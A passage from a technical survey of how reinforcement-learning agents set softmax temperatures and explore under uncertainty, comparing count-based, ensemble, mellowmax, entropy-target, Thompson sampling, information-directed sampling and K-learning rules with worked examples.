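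In the example with true values 1 and 0, the advantage has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so β is 1. A hundred times as much data would cut the variance to 0.02 and raise β to 100. Fox's β grows in proportion to the number of samples, which supports the linear schedule, whereas the square-root law would raise β only tenfold. Fox's rule removes the bias from an update, while the square-root law gives the best worst-case guarantee for a policy.

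Neither rule makes the policy's probabilities match the agent's beliefs. The figures that follow come from a short calculation, not a published source. Suppose an agent with no prior preference uses its estimated gap and variance in Fox's formula. If the gap is half its standard error, the higher-rated action has a 69% probability of being better, but the softmax policy chooses it 62% of the time. At one standard error, the figures are 84% and 88%. At two, they are 97.7% and 99.97%, so the policy chooses the lower-rated action about once in 3,000 decisions, although that action has about a one in 44 chance of being better.

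The formula also requires the true mean advantage, and an agent that knew this would already know which action to take. Fox substitutes estimates and leaves open how much this reduces accuracy. His experiment used a similar gridworld, with each of the eight directions written as three binary choices. He kept 20 tables of values, started them at the true optimal values plus noise, and computed β from their mean and variance. Over ten runs, the error fell faster with this β than with half that value, twice that value, or no limit on β. Because the tables started unbiased, the experiment shows that the formula can avoid adding bias, but not that it works from poor initial values.

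### Counting visits

The amount of data behind an estimate is easy to record when there are few states. Hu, Abbeel and Fox (2021), in *Count-Based Temperature Scheduling for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, set β(s) = κn(s), where n(s) is the number of updates the agent has made in state s and κ is a small constant. A state the agent first reaches late in training therefore starts with a low β.

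Besides Fox's formula, they give an argument based on algorithms that penalise each new policy for departing from the previous one rather than from a fixed reference. If the action values stayed the same, i updates, each with weight κ, would multiply together to give a softmax policy with β = κi. The same compounding made the Blahut–Arimoto updates greedy in the one-state example.

In a video game an agent rarely sees exactly the same screen twice, so Hu and colleagues used a pseudo-count. A density model assigns each screen a probability, and the pseudo-count depends on how much that probability would rise if the model were trained on the screen once more. If it would rise from 0.10 to 0.11, the pseudo-count is 8.9. The probability of a familiar screen would barely rise, so its pseudo-count is high.

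The small test used a chain of five states with two actions each. Every reward had noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the best policy earned 0.6 per episode. Averaged over 1,000 runs of 300 episodes, the count-based method learned faster and earned more than Q-learning and soft Q-learning with β fixed at 10, 100 or 1,000. It also had the highest average score in four of six Atari games, but each game had only three runs and the scores varied very widely. In Q\*bert, it scored 875 against 828 for the best fixed β, and both standard deviations exceeded 1,200.

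Counts leave out some of what determines uncertainty. They do not depend on how noisy the rewards are, so someone still has to choose κ. They also combine visits across all of a state's actions. If the delivery robot goes left 400 times and right four times, the state's count is 404, although the uncertainty about which corridor is better comes almost entirely from having only four trips to the right. In the Atari version, the agent learns from stored experience, and replaying an old transition raises the pseudo-count although it provides no new evidence.

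### Asking several estimates

An agent can also train an ensemble of value functions and measure how much they agree. In *Temporal-Difference Value Estimation via Uncertainty-Guided Soft Updates*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2021) searched in each state for the β at which the soft value, averaged over the ensemble, equals the highest average action value. This search applies the existence argument numerically, with the ensemble in place of the oracle, and it works for any number of actions.

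Suppose each member of the ensemble assigns a value of 1 to one of two actions and 0 to the other. If the members are evenly split over which is better, the solution is β = 0. If two out of three agree, it is 1.44, and if nine out of ten agree, it is 6.9. With full agreement there is no finite solution, and the update uses the maximum. The same happens if one member assigns the actions values of 1 and 0 and another assigns them 10 and 9. Their estimates of the state's value differ widely, but both rank the same action first, so taking the maximum adds no bias.

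With a small ensemble, the highest average is slightly too high. Liang and colleagues compensate by multiplying β by a constant, often 0.5. In a gridworld, this reduced the early overestimate and produced a better policy than Q-learning after 10,000 updates. After 500,000 interactions per game, the method outscored two strong algorithms, Rainbow DQN and PPO, in most of 25 Atari games.

The full agent also had an exploration bonus and other additions, so its Atari scores cannot be attributed to the temperature alone. In five runs on each of four games, a simpler version without two of those additions showed an association between lower bias and better scores. The method still relies on the ensemble to represent uncertainty. Networks trained on the same experience can all make the same mistake in a state, and their agreement there would produce a high β.

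*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) describes an agent, VAPOR-lite, that sets its temperatures equal to uncertainties estimated by an ensemble of reward predictors. The theoretical bound on the reward it loses while learning grows at the same rate as the bound for the method it simplifies. If the estimated uncertainty shrinks like a standard error, β grows with the square root of the amount of data, as in the PAC-Bayes bound, rather than linearly.

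Most of these learners keep no model of the environment. The older *Control of exploitation–exploration meta-parameter in reinforcement learning* (Ishii, Yoshida and Yoshimoto, 2002) is closer to Fox and Tishby's setting. Its method controls how randomly actions are selected by an agent that estimates transition probabilities by Bayesian inference, gradually giving older data less weight.

Two recent methods respond to uncertainty without adjusting a temperature. *Uncertainty-driven Adaptive Exploration* (2025) can use any measure of uncertainty to decide when an agent switches between exploring and exploiting. Zu and Zhang (2026), in *Revisiting TD Target Aggregation under Uncertainty in Q-Learning*, train a model of the dynamics and use its one-step predictions to help compare the actions available in the next state. They prove that this reduces overestimation and report more stable training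 on control tasks and Atari games. The method keeps Q-learning's solution as the model's error shrinks, so it depends on the model becoming accurate.

### Reading the values alone

Other rules adjust randomness using only the action values or recent changes in them. VDBE-Softmax, which Tokic and Palm introduced in 2011, gives each state its own probability of exploring. This probability rises when updates change the state's values a lot and falls when the values settle. When the agent explores, it chooses its action with softmax. In a domestic robot task, *Action Selection Methods in a Robotic Reinforcement Learning Scenario* found that VDBE-Softmax collected more reward, and sooner, than ε-greedy, plain softmax or an earlier version of the rule without softmax.

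Large changes in the values are a reasonable sign of inexperience when rewards are predictable. But with random rewards and a constant learning rate, the values never stop changing. The rule doesn't distinguish these changes from ones caused by model uncertainty, so the agent keeps exploring after it has learned all it can.

Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a state-dependent temperature for another reason. They showed that planning with the average value under a softmax policy can have two solutions at the same β. In their two-state example with a discount factor of 0.98, a learning algorithm with β = 16.55 jumped back and forth between the solutions. Fox's two-action method uses the same average, so G-learning's proof of convergence does not apply to it.

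Asadi and Littman's alternative, mellowmax, is the soft value with a uniform reference, and it always leads to a single solution. On 200 random MDPs, planning with the softmax average failed to finish within 1,000 iterations in eight cases, while planning with mellowmax finished every time. They then choose the most random policy whose expected value equals the mellowmax value, which is a softmax policy whose β differs between states. In a taxi task, this policy did no worse than ordinary softmax, and in a lunar lander task, its best setting beat the best setting of ordinary softmax.

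Mellowmax's parameter, ω, stays fixed, and the β it produces depends only on the action values. At ω = 7, the robot's original gap of 1/7 between left and right gives a β of 3.4. If the gap were ten times as large, β would fall to 1.8. In Fox's formula, by contrast, a larger gap raises β for a given amount of noise. Mellowmax's state-dependent temperature makes the calculation stable, but it does not measure confidence.

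### A target for entropy

Soft actor-critic adds a reward for entropy, weighted by the temperature. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that the temperature is hard to set by hand because the same value produces different amounts of randomness in different tasks and at different stages of training. The paper therefore treats entropy as a constraint. The designer chooses a target entropy, and the algorithm raises the temperature when the policy's entropy is below the target and lowers it when the entropy is above. According to *Mind Your Entropy* (2025), this keeps the policy's entropy near the target in all situations.

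The rule fixes the amount of randomness and adjusts the temperature to produce it, so the randomness cannot follow model uncertainty. Suppose the robot's target is 0.582 nats, the entropy of its earlier softmax policy. With one junction and two corridors, it will choose its preferred corridor 73.1% of the time, whether it has had four trials or 400. If new data doubled the estimated gap, the algorithm would halve β to restore the same probabilities. When many states share one temperature, the policy is more random in states where the values are close together, but scarce data still does not make it more random.

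The next table applies four rules to the robot's junction, treating each trip as a single decision. The success frequencies stay at 0.75 on the left and 0.5 on the right as the number of trials changes. Fox's formula uses the estimated gap and variance.

| Rule | β: 4 left, 4 right | β: 400 left, 4 right | β: 400 left, 400 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit count, κ = 0.01 | 0.08 | 4.04 | 8.00 |
| Fox's formula | 4.6 | 7.9 | 457 |
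| Mellowmax policy, ω = 7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Target entropy, 0.582 nats | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Another 396 trips down the left corridor alone multiply the count-based β by 50, but Fox's β less than doubles because the right corridor is still the main source of uncertainty.

### When the entropy bonus misleads

An entropy reward can also lead an agent to a bad policy when nothing is uncertain. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example in which the agent first chooses between a good state and a bad one. Actions are numbers from −1 to 1. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 earn a reward of 1 and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. An agent that can control its actions precisely should choose the good state.

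The entropy bonus reverses this preference at the temperature of 1 that Zhang and colleagues use. Ignoring discounting, the soft value of the good state is log 0.2 + 1, or −0.61, because only a narrow range of actions is acceptable there. The soft value of the bad state is log 2 − 1, or −0.31, because the agent can act completely at random there without making things worse. The policy that maximises reward plus entropy therefore chooses the good state only 42% of the time. It would prefer the good state at any temperature below about 0.87. In the experiment, soft actor-critic learned actions that led to the bad state, while PPO, their example of an algorithm without the entropy objective, learned to choose the good state.

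Such traps are provably possible in any MDP with continuous actions. Inserting extra states after a chosen state can make the entropy-seeking policy follow any desired distribution at that state, without changing the policy that earns the most reward. Doing this at every state can make the entropy-seeking policy as bad as the worst policy in the original problem. More data would not help, since the result concerns the policy the algorithm converges to.

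Their larger experiments compared soft actor-critic with PPO on six simulated control tasks. PPO did better at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. All three tasks have moments when only a few actions avoid failure. Soft actor-critic did better on the other three, including Hopper, where leaning forward was risky and looked poor at the time but led to higher rewards later.

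Zhang and colleagues then trained a second value function without the entropy bonus. Where the two value functions disagreed strongly, the modified algorithm used the one trained without the bonus. This mostly corrected the vehicle's and the quadrotor's mistakes at critical moments, though the researchers consider the comparison impractical in problems with many dimensions. Unlike a target entropy, the correction varies from state to state, but it depends on how much the bonus distorts the values rather than on the amount of data.

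Removing the bonus can also do harm. *ReFoCUS* (2025) trained a policy to select frames from a video. Without an entropy bonus, the policy soon became nearly deterministic and stopped finding better combinations of frames. A bonus with a fixed weight of 0.001 prevented this. The bonus helped by making the policy try more varied frames during training, and it required no estimate of uncertainty.

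## Exploration by softmax and by measured uncertainty

Softmax can keep an agent trying different actions while it gathers data, as the entropy bonus does in *ReFoCUS*. This use of softmax is called Boltzmann exploration, and the data gathered has to justify the randomness.

### An argument from description length

Still and Precup, in *An information-theoretic approach to curiosity-driven reinforcement learning*, treat an action as a compressed summary of the state. If a large group of states calls for the same action, the agent needs to know only which group it is in. Among all policies with a given expected return, they look for the one whose actions contain the least information about the state, because it takes the fewest bits to specify. They vary the policy at a single time step and get the same form as Fox and Tishby's policy, a softmax weighted by each action's overall frequency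 p(a). Fixing the policy's entropy instead of its information gives a plain softmax without that weight.

Boltzmann exploration is therefore optimal in that it gets the most return for a given description length or a given amount of randomness. But the agent may learn slowly, because nothing in the objective rewards it for collecting useful data. Still and Precup concede that the theory up to this point has no notion of curiosity.

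They supply one by adding a reward for predictive power, the mutual information between the current state and action together and the next state. The policy becomes

π(a | s) ∝ p(a) exp{[KL(P(· | s, a), P̄) + αQ(s, a)]/λ},

where P̄ is the overall distribution of next states, α is the weight on return and λ is the temperature. The KL term is largest for actions whose outcomes differ most from where the agent usually ends up. Suppose an agent spends 90% of its time in one room and 10% in another, and can choose which to enter next. The familiar room earns a bonus of −ln 0.9, or 0.11, and the other earns −ln 0.1, or 2.30. With α = 1, the agent favours the less familiar room unless the other is worth at least 2.2 more. The bonus still applies when λ approaches zero and the policy becomes deterministic, so this kind of exploration does not depend on randomness.

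The bonus does not simply favour predictable places either. In one of Still and Precup's examples, the agent can control its next state when it is in state 0, but from state 1 it moves to either state with equal probability. An agent that always stayed in state 0 would have a perfectly predictable future with nothing in it to predict. With no reward at stake, the policy with the most predictive power stays there with probability 3/4 on each visit. (The predictive information is then 0.585 bits. The paper prints about 5/4 bits, more than the one bit that a two-valued state can hold.)

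In that example the agent knows the transition probabilities exactly, yet it still leaves the reliable state a quarter of the time. The bonus depends on the transition probabilities themselves, not on how much data supports them, and it does not fade as the model improves. Still and Precup justify this by pointing out that an environment may change. They report no experiments.

### Four trials or a thousand

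Plain softmax also ignores how uncertain each estimate is. Suppose one action has an average reward of 0.5 over 1,000 trials, another has an average of 0.4, and individual rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5. At β = 10, softmax picks the second action 27% of the time, whether its average comes from 4 trials or from 1,000. After 4 trials, the standard error of that average is 0.25, so the second action could easily be the better one and is worth trying. After 1,000 trials of each, the gap is about 4.5 standard errors, and nearly all of those choices are wasted.

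Thompson sampling distinguishes the two cases. The agent keeps a posterior, meaning its beliefs after seeing the data, and repeats three steps:

1. Draw a value for each action at random from the posterior.
2. Take the action with the highest draw.
3. Update the posterior with the resulting reward.

If beliefs are normal distributions centred on the averages, this method picks the second action about 34% of the time after 4 trials and about four times in a million after 1,000 trials. The probability of choosing each action equals the posterior probability that it is the best, so the method is also called probability matching.

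Thompson sampling makes the policy exactly as random as the agent is uncertain about which action is best, which is what Fox and Tishby wanted information costs to do. It requires a posterior but no β or information penalty.

*Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (O'Donoghue, 2018) describes an agent in an MDP that draws a complete model from its posterior at the start of each episode, computes that model's optimal policy and follows it until the episode ends. Within an episode the agent can act deterministically. It plans like a certainty-equivalent planner, but uses the randomly drawn model instead of the best estimate.

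### Why no single schedule works

*Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2017) shows what goes wrong when β is raised over time to repair softmax in bandits, where an agent chooses repeatedly among the same actions. The paper measures performance by regret, the total expected reward lost by not always taking the best action. For good algorithms, regret on a fixed problem grows only as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

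If β rises too slowly, softmax picks worse actions too often even when its estimates are perfect. When two actions' average rewards differ by Δ, it picks the worse one with probability 1/(1 + exp(βΔ)). To keep the regret logarithmic in the round number t, β has to grow at least as fast as log(t)/Δ. With Δ = 0.1 and β = 2 log t, the agent still picks the worse action 6% of the time in round one million.

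If β rises too quickly, bad luck at the start can make the agent settle permanently on a worse action. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while the better one gives 1 with probability 0.5 + Δ and 0 otherwise. Suppose Δ is 0.1, β is 4 log t and the agent begins by trying each action once. The better action fails on its first trial 40% of the time, leaving its estimated reward at zero. Until the agent tries it again, the chance of choosing it in a later round t is 1/(1 + t²). This chance shrinks so fast that, after a first failure, the agent has a 0.68 probability of never trying the better action again. The agent therefore stays with the worse action forever in at least 27% of runs, and its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

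A schedule fixed in advance has to work for every possible gap. For gaps below 0.5, logarithmic regret requires β to rise faster than 2 log t, but when β rises that fast, the agent can get stuck choosing the wrong action.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues find a schedule with logarithmic regret for a designer who knows the gap Δ and the total number of rounds T. With K actions, β stays at 1 for 16eK log(T)/Δ² rounds and then follows log(tΔ²)/Δ. They call this schedule nonmonotone, although its β never falls. It succeeds because the designer can make the first phase long enough for the problem. With the ten actions, million rounds and gap of 0.01 in their experiment, that phase would last 60 million rounds.

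### Noise that shrinks with each trial

Their better remedy builds on another way to draw from a softmax distribution, in which the agent adds random noise to every estimate and takes the action with the highest total. If the noise comes from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, with scale 1/β for every action, the choice probabilities are exactly those of softmax. Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration instead gives action i noise of scale C/√N_i, where N_i is the number of times the agent has tried it. Each action's noise then shrinks like a standard error, so an action with few trials still has a chance of being chosen.

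With C set to the noise level σ of the rewards, the regret is at most of order

Σ σ² log²(TΔ_i²/σ²)/Δ_i,

where the sum runs over the suboptimal actions and Δ_i is each one's gap. Whatever the gaps are, the regret also stays below 200σ√(KT) log K. Neither guarantee requires the designer to know the gaps or T. The standard comparison is UCB, which adds to each estimate a margin that shrinks with the number of trials and takes the highest total without any randomness. Its regret on a fixed problem grows as log T instead of log² T, but its bound across all gaps, of order √(KT log T), grows slightly faster with T.

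In the experiment, nine actions succeeded half the time and the tenth 51% of the time. Some softmax schedules did reasonably well when their parameters happened to suit the problem. When the experimenters set the first 5,000 rewards of the best action to zero, every softmax schedule failed to identify it, while UCB and Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration still performed well. This was a stress test, since 5,000 failures in a row would practically never happen by chance, but a few early failures can cause the same problem. *Almost Boltzmann Exploration* (2019) proposes a different fix, adding a small amount of pure exploration to softmax.

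### Weighing regret against information

Thompson sampling takes only actions that might be the best, which can be a serious limitation. *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) gives an example. One of K actions yields a reward of 1 and the others yield nothing. A further action never yields more than 0.5, but the exact amount reveals which of the K actions is the best. Thompson sampling never takes this revealing action, because it cannot be the best. With K = 100, Thompson sampling instead tries the others one at a time and fails 49.5 times on average. Taking the revealing action once identifies the best action, and yields on average 0.97 less reward than the best action would have.

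Their alternative, information-directed sampling, works as follows:

1. For each action, compute the expected regret of taking it now.
2. For each action, compute the mutual information between the identity of the best action and the next observation. This is the expected fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs about which action is best.
3. Choose the action probabilities that minimise the square of the expected regret divided by the expected information, and draw an action.

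The rule never needs to randomize among more than two actions. In the example with average rewards of 0.5 and 0.4, when the second action has had only 4 trials, the expected regret is 0.058 for the first action and 0.158 for the second. Almost all the information comes from the second action, so the rule picks it with probability 0.058/(0.158 − 0.058), or 58%.

Randomness lets information-directed sampling keep testing an uncertain action without choosing it every time. Suppose one action is known to succeed half the time, and another succeeds either 75% or 25% of the time. A deterministic rule that depends only on the agent's beliefs may choose the known action. The agent then learns nothing, so its beliefs stay the same and it makes the same choice forever. A rule that always picks the unknown action fails 75% of the time if that action is the poor one. Information-directed sampling chooses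 between the two at random, and tries the unknown action 12.5% of the time when the agent gives it a 10% chance of being the good kind. A deterministic rule that also tracked the time could schedule occasional trials instead.

It also matters what the agent seeks information about. Russo and Van Roy describe a shop that can display any number of products, and learns which one the customer chooses and how much the customer values it. Displaying everything is best whatever the customer's tastes. An agent rewarded for information about those tastes would still start hiding the customer's favourites to learn how the rest rank. Information-directed sampling displays everything, because the best action is known from the start and there is no information to gain about it.

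The method's regret bound grows with the entropy of the agent's initial beliefs about which action is best. In simulations of three standard kinds of bandit, the method outperformed both UCB and Thompson sampling. But it can require a lot of computation, because the mutual information can be hard to evaluate and the number of actions may be enormous.

### A softmax policy with an uncertainty bonus

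O'Donoghue's K-learning keeps the softmax form but changes both the values and the temperature. It assigns an uncertain quantity X the value τ log E[exp(X/τ)], where τ is the temperature and the expectation is over the agent's beliefs. For a normal belief, this equals the mean plus a bonus equal to the variance divided by 2τ, so uncertain actions get higher values. Apart from the plain average, this is the only valuation of its kind in which the value of a sum of independent quantities equals the sum of their values. The agent can therefore pass the bonuses from state to state through a Bellman equation.

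In each episode, the agent updates its posterior, sets τ, and adds to each reward a bonus for uncertainty about both rewards and transitions. It then solves the soft Bellman equation and acts by softmax on the resulting K-values at the same τ. The agent can lower τ on a schedule, roughly as 1/√t, where t is now the number of episodes, or it can solve a convex optimisation problem for the τ that gives the tightest upper bound on the optimal value. As τ falls, the bonus for a neglected action slowly rises until the agent tries it again.

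With L steps per episode, S states, A actions and T steps in total, K-learning's regret, averaged over the agent's prior, is at most of order L^(3/2)√(SAT), ignoring logarithms. This is within a factor of L of the best that any algorithm can guarantee. Without the bonuses, the equations are those of soft Q-learning, which O'Donoghue notes has no regret guarantee. If the agent is certain of everything, the best τ is zero and K-learning reduces to ordinary greedy planning.

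The next table gives the probability that each rule picks the action whose average reward is 0.4. Except for the softmax and Thompson figures already given, the probabilities come from a further calculation with the same normal beliefs, not from a published source. K-learning uses its optimised temperature.

| Rule | What it uses besides the averages | 4 trials | 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, β = 10 | Nothing | 27% | 27% |
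| Boltzmann–Gumbel, C = 0.5 | Number of trials of each action | 48% | 0.2% |
| UCB, C = 0.5 | Number of trials of each action | 100% | 0% |
| Thompson sampling | Posterior probability that each action is best | 34% | 0.0004% |
| Information-directed sampling | Mutual information between best action and next observation | 58% | 0% |
| K-learning | Variance of beliefs, and entropy of the policy | 62% | 3% |

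The rules that respond to the number of trials differ in how random they make the agent, and UCB is not random. In K-learning, the best β is 5.9 when the second action has had 4 trials and 34 when it has had 1,000. K-learning is the closest of these rules to Fox and Tishby's proposal, because it trades value against the policy's entropy at a temperature set by the agent's uncertainty. But it also raises the value of uncertain actions, which an information penalty does not.

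### Deciding what is worth learning

An agent in a complicated environment may never have time to learn everything about it. *Deciding What to Model* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2022) gives the example of an environment in which an agent performs N separate tasks at once, and the nth task gives a reward of at most 1/n. Posterior sampling keeps exploring until it has learned all the tasks, however little reward the later ones give. If N is 1,000, the first 100 tasks account for 69% of the largest possible reward, so an agent with limited time might do well to ignore the rest.

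In their method, the agent uses rate-distortion theory and its current beliefs to work out a simplified MDP in each episode, which it tries to learn instead of the true one. The simplified MDP should carry as little information as possible about the true environment while keeping the expected loss from planning with it below a chosen limit. The method generalises posterior sampling. Its regret bound has one form for the simplest model that achieves a given level of performance and another for the best model within a given limit on the agent's capacity.

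Fox and Tishby apply the same mathematics to the information between state and action. Arumugam and Van Roy instead limit the mutual information between the true environment and the model the agent aims to learn. Their limit directly affects how much data the agent needs. Limiting the information between state and action simplifies the policy, but an agent can still need a lot of data to find a very simple policy.

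### The case for keeping softmax

The alternatives to softmax require a lot of computation. Thompson sampling in an MDP needs a posterior over models and a new plan for every draw, and O'Donoghue considers it practical only for very small problems, despite attempts to extend it. Softmax needs only the action values the agent already has. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2025) describes it as simple and numerically stable, and proves that, with two common ways of estimating values, the policy converges if the temperature is high enough, even when the model behind the estimates is wrong. *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* (2026) attributes the wide use of softmax to its simplicity, and analyses Q-learning with a β that grows as the logarithm of the number of steps.

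Softmax also does little harm if the score it uses already includes uncertainty. *B3O* (2026) studies Bayesian optimisation, the search for the maximum of a function that takes substantial resources to evaluate. It applies softmax to a UCB score. With a suitable schedule for β, this adds only a negligible term to the regret bound for always taking the highest score. The weakness that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues found comes more from the averages softmax usually uses than from the softmax formula.

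In *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, Lattimore (2026) proves a regret bound of order k log(k) log(n)/η for an algorithm that adjusts the parameters of a softmax policy directly, where k is the number of actions, n the number of rounds and η the learning rate. The bound requires η to be small relative to the square of the smallest gap, so a designer who doesn't know the gaps can't be sure of choosing a small enough η.

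The most detailed recent comparison favours softmax when there are many good actions. In *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits*, Overman and Bayati (2026) took their motivation from language-model training methods that reinforce successful answers without tracking uncertainty, though they present the connection only as an analogy. They drew each action's success rate uniformly between 0 and 1. With 20 actions and 50,000 rounds, softmax had an average regret of 604, compared with 1,056 for a greedy rule that first tried each action once and 102 for Thompson sampling. With 400 actions and 5,000 rounds, softmax had slightly lower regret than Thompson sampling, at 398 against 444.

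Their explanation is that with hundreds of actions, many are close to the best. When softmax does not pick the action that looks best, it usually picks another good one, and it loses little if it gives up on a good action too early. For success rates like these, they prove that softmax's regret grows roughly as m + T/m, where m is the number of actions. The greedy rule's regret grows at the same rate.

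However, this is weak support for randomness. Their schedule raises β to twice the number of actions by the last round. With 400 actions, β ends at 800, so a difference of 0.01 in average reward makes the action with the higher average about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen. The policy is then nearly greedy, and with about 50 or more actions its results match those of the greedy rule. Softmax clearly beat greedy choice only when there were few actions, and in those cases Thompson sampling beat both by a wide margin.

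Overman and Bayati also tested a reference policy based on prior guesses of each action's success rate. With 20 actions, 50,000 rounds and noisy guesses, it raised softmax's average regret from 721 to 1,448. The reference sharpened along with β, so a guess always counted as much as the average of all the data. They then replaced the averages with posterior means, in which a guess counts as only four trials and is soon outweighed by data. With 2,000 actions and equally noisy guesses, this version of softmax had an average regret of 174, compared with 1,166 for Thompson sampling and about 2,000 for ordinary softmax. The weight this rule gives each guess depends on how many times the agent has tried the action, although Overman and Bayati describe the rule as ignoring uncertainty.

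## When an uncertain model calls for a random policy

An agent that has finished gathering data no longer needs to explore. A short argument shows that such an agent never needs to act at random either, however uncertain its model. The argument assumes three things:

1. The agent's belief is a correct posterior, which gives each possible model the probability that the data and a sound prior justify.
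2. The agent remembers everything it has seen and done.
3. The goal is the highest expected return, averaged over the models in the belief and over chance within each model.

### Tossing the coins in advance

An agent following a random policy could make all its random choices in advance, one for every history (sequence of states and actions) that could arise. This wouldn't change its expected return, because an agent with full memory never meets the same history twice. Once the choices are made, the agent is following a deterministic policy. The random policy's expected return is therefore an average of the expected returns of deterministic policies, and at least one of these does at least as well as the average.

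This supports deterministic policies, but not the certainty-equivalent plan specifically. With the same starting belief as before, and after four trials of each corridor, the delivery robot expects to get through 67% of the time on the left and 50% on the right. Each further failure lowers its expectation for that corridor. Its best plan is to go left twice and, if both trips fail, to treat the corridors as equally good and keep taking whichever then has the higher expected rate. This plan is worth 0.7856, compared with 0.7851 for always going left (an unpublished calculation). The robot responds to uncertainty by changing course after failures, without choosing at random.

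Deterministic policies are also easier to defend. In medical treatment, for example, practitioners may not accept a random number generator making part of the decision (Grand-Clément, 2026, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*). But the argument proves only that a good deterministic policy exists, and finding it can be hard. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes exact planning over a posterior as intractable in all but the simplest problems.

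### Guessing without a memory

Memory matters because a memoryless agent can't tell a second visit to a state from the first. With a deterministic policy, it has to repeat whatever it did before, including its mistakes, whereas with a random policy it may do something else.

The effect is clearest in a guessing problem. An agent has to guess which of several answers is right, and keeps guessing until it succeeds, without remembering its earlier guesses. Let p_i be its belief that answer i is right and π_i the probability that it guesses i on any try. If i is right, the agent needs 1/π_i tries on average, so its overall average is

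Σ p_i/π_i.

Shifting a little probability from one answer to another changes this sum at a rate equal to the difference between their values of p_i/π_i². At the minimum no such shift can help, so p_i/π_i² must be the same for every answer. This makes π_i proportional to √p_i, and the average number of tries is then (Σ √p_i)². With beliefs of 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, the square roots are 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 1.6, so the average is 2.56.

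| Rule | Memory | Average tries |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the likeliest answer | No | Infinite |
| Guess uniformly | No | 4 |
| Match the beliefs | No | 4 |
| Square-root rule | No | 2.56 |
| Thompson sampling, ruling out wrong answers | Yes | 1.47 |
| Try the answers in order of belief | Yes | 1.30 |

Matching the beliefs is no better than ignoring them, because each answer adds p_i/p_i = 1 to the expected number of tries, so the total equals the number of answers. The square-root rule spreads its guesses more evenly than the beliefs, giving the least likely answer 6.25% of the tries. An agent that remembers its guesses does best without randomness, by trying the answers in order from most to least likely.

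The square-root rule is a softmax policy with log p_i as the value of answer i and β = ½. With β = 1, the policy would choose each answer with probability p_i, and with β = 0 it would guess uniformly. Here a fixed temperature makes the policy's randomness follow the agent's uncertainty because the values are computed from the agent's beliefs, whereas ordinary action values contain only expected returns.

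A memoryless agent does not always need to randomise. Suppose each wrong guess carries a penalty of 1 and the agent discounts later penalties by γ per step. The best policy then sets π_i to (c√p_i − (1 − γ))/γ wherever this is positive and to zero elsewhere, with c chosen to make the probabilities sum to 1. This extends Ghosh and colleagues' undiscounted result by a short derivation that is not in their paper. At γ = 0.9, the agent guesses the most likely answer 69% of the time and the next two 16% each, and it never tries the fourth. At γ = 2/3 or below, it always guesses the most likely answer, because the penalty for being wrong forever is too small to justify less likely guesses now. Similarly, the delivery robot, with its discount factor of 0.5 and four trials of each corridor, does best by always going left, even without memory.

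*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) derives the square-root rule for whole episodes. The agent has a belief about which trajectory solves a hidden task, and it repeats episodes until it produces that trajectory. The best memoryless policy produces each trajectory with probability proportional to the square root of the belief, provided that some policy can achieve those probabilities. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds an entropy bonus to the reward, finds this policy if the reward for a trajectory is half the logarithm of the belief.

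In their experiment on ten random five-armed bandits, the number of tries converged to the smallest possible. This confirms the algebra, but the researchers had computed the rewards from the beliefs. For an ordinary reward, the result shows only that the entropy-seeking policy is optimal for some hidden-task problem, which may not be the one the agent faces. One of their motivating examples also fits the theory poorly. A doctor who tries one medicine after another until the patient recovers can keep notes, and would do better trying the medicines in order than drawing one at random each week.

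### One hidden model per episode

Ghosh and colleagues generalise the guessing problem to any uncertain environment. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent doesn't see the whole state. They define an epistemic POMDP, in which the hidden part is the identity of the true model. Each episode begins with a draw of one model from the posterior, and the agent acts in it until the episode ends without learning which model it is. If the prior is correct, the agent's expected return in this artificial problem equals its expected return in the real environment. A lack of data therefore makes the problem partially observable, even when the agent can see the whole state of the real environment.

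The epistemic POMDP thus extends the case for randomness in Fox and Tishby's reactive agents to memoryless agents that see the full state but don't know the model.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea on photographs of clothing. An agent had up to 20 attempts to name the item in a picture and lost 1 point for each wrong answer. They trained a deep Q-network on 10,000 pictures and tested it on new ones. The policy was deterministic, so when its first answer was wrong, it kept repeating that answer. Two variants matched it in training and did better on the new pictures. One guessed at random after a wrong first answer, and the other tried the labels in order of confidence.

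The best action under uncertainty may be one that no single model recommends. In another of their examples, an agent has three actions and two equally likely models. Under the first model, action A earns 1 and action B loses 2. Under the second, these rewards are swapped. The third action always earns nothing. The optimal policy is always A under the first model and always B under the second, but each policy loses 0.5 per step on average across the two models, so a memoryless agent should always take the third action. That policy is deterministic, and no mixture of the models' optimal policies could produce it. If the agent can remember rewards and its discount factor is above 1/3, it does better by trying A once to learn which model is correct.

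These examples bear on Fox and Tishby's proposal. Ghosh and colleagues hold that the randomness of the best memoryless policy reflects the agent's uncertainty about its environment. Such an agent might act deterministically in a maze like those it trained on but try exits at random in an unfamiliar one. They also prove that an entropy bonus, or any other general-purpose source of randomness that ignores the posterior, can produce a policy arbitrarily worse than the best one. Matching the policy's randomness to the agent's uncertainty can therefore be desirable, but a penalty that ignores the posterior will not reliably achieve it.

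Their practical method, LEEP, uses a KL penalty with a reference that does depend on uncertainty:

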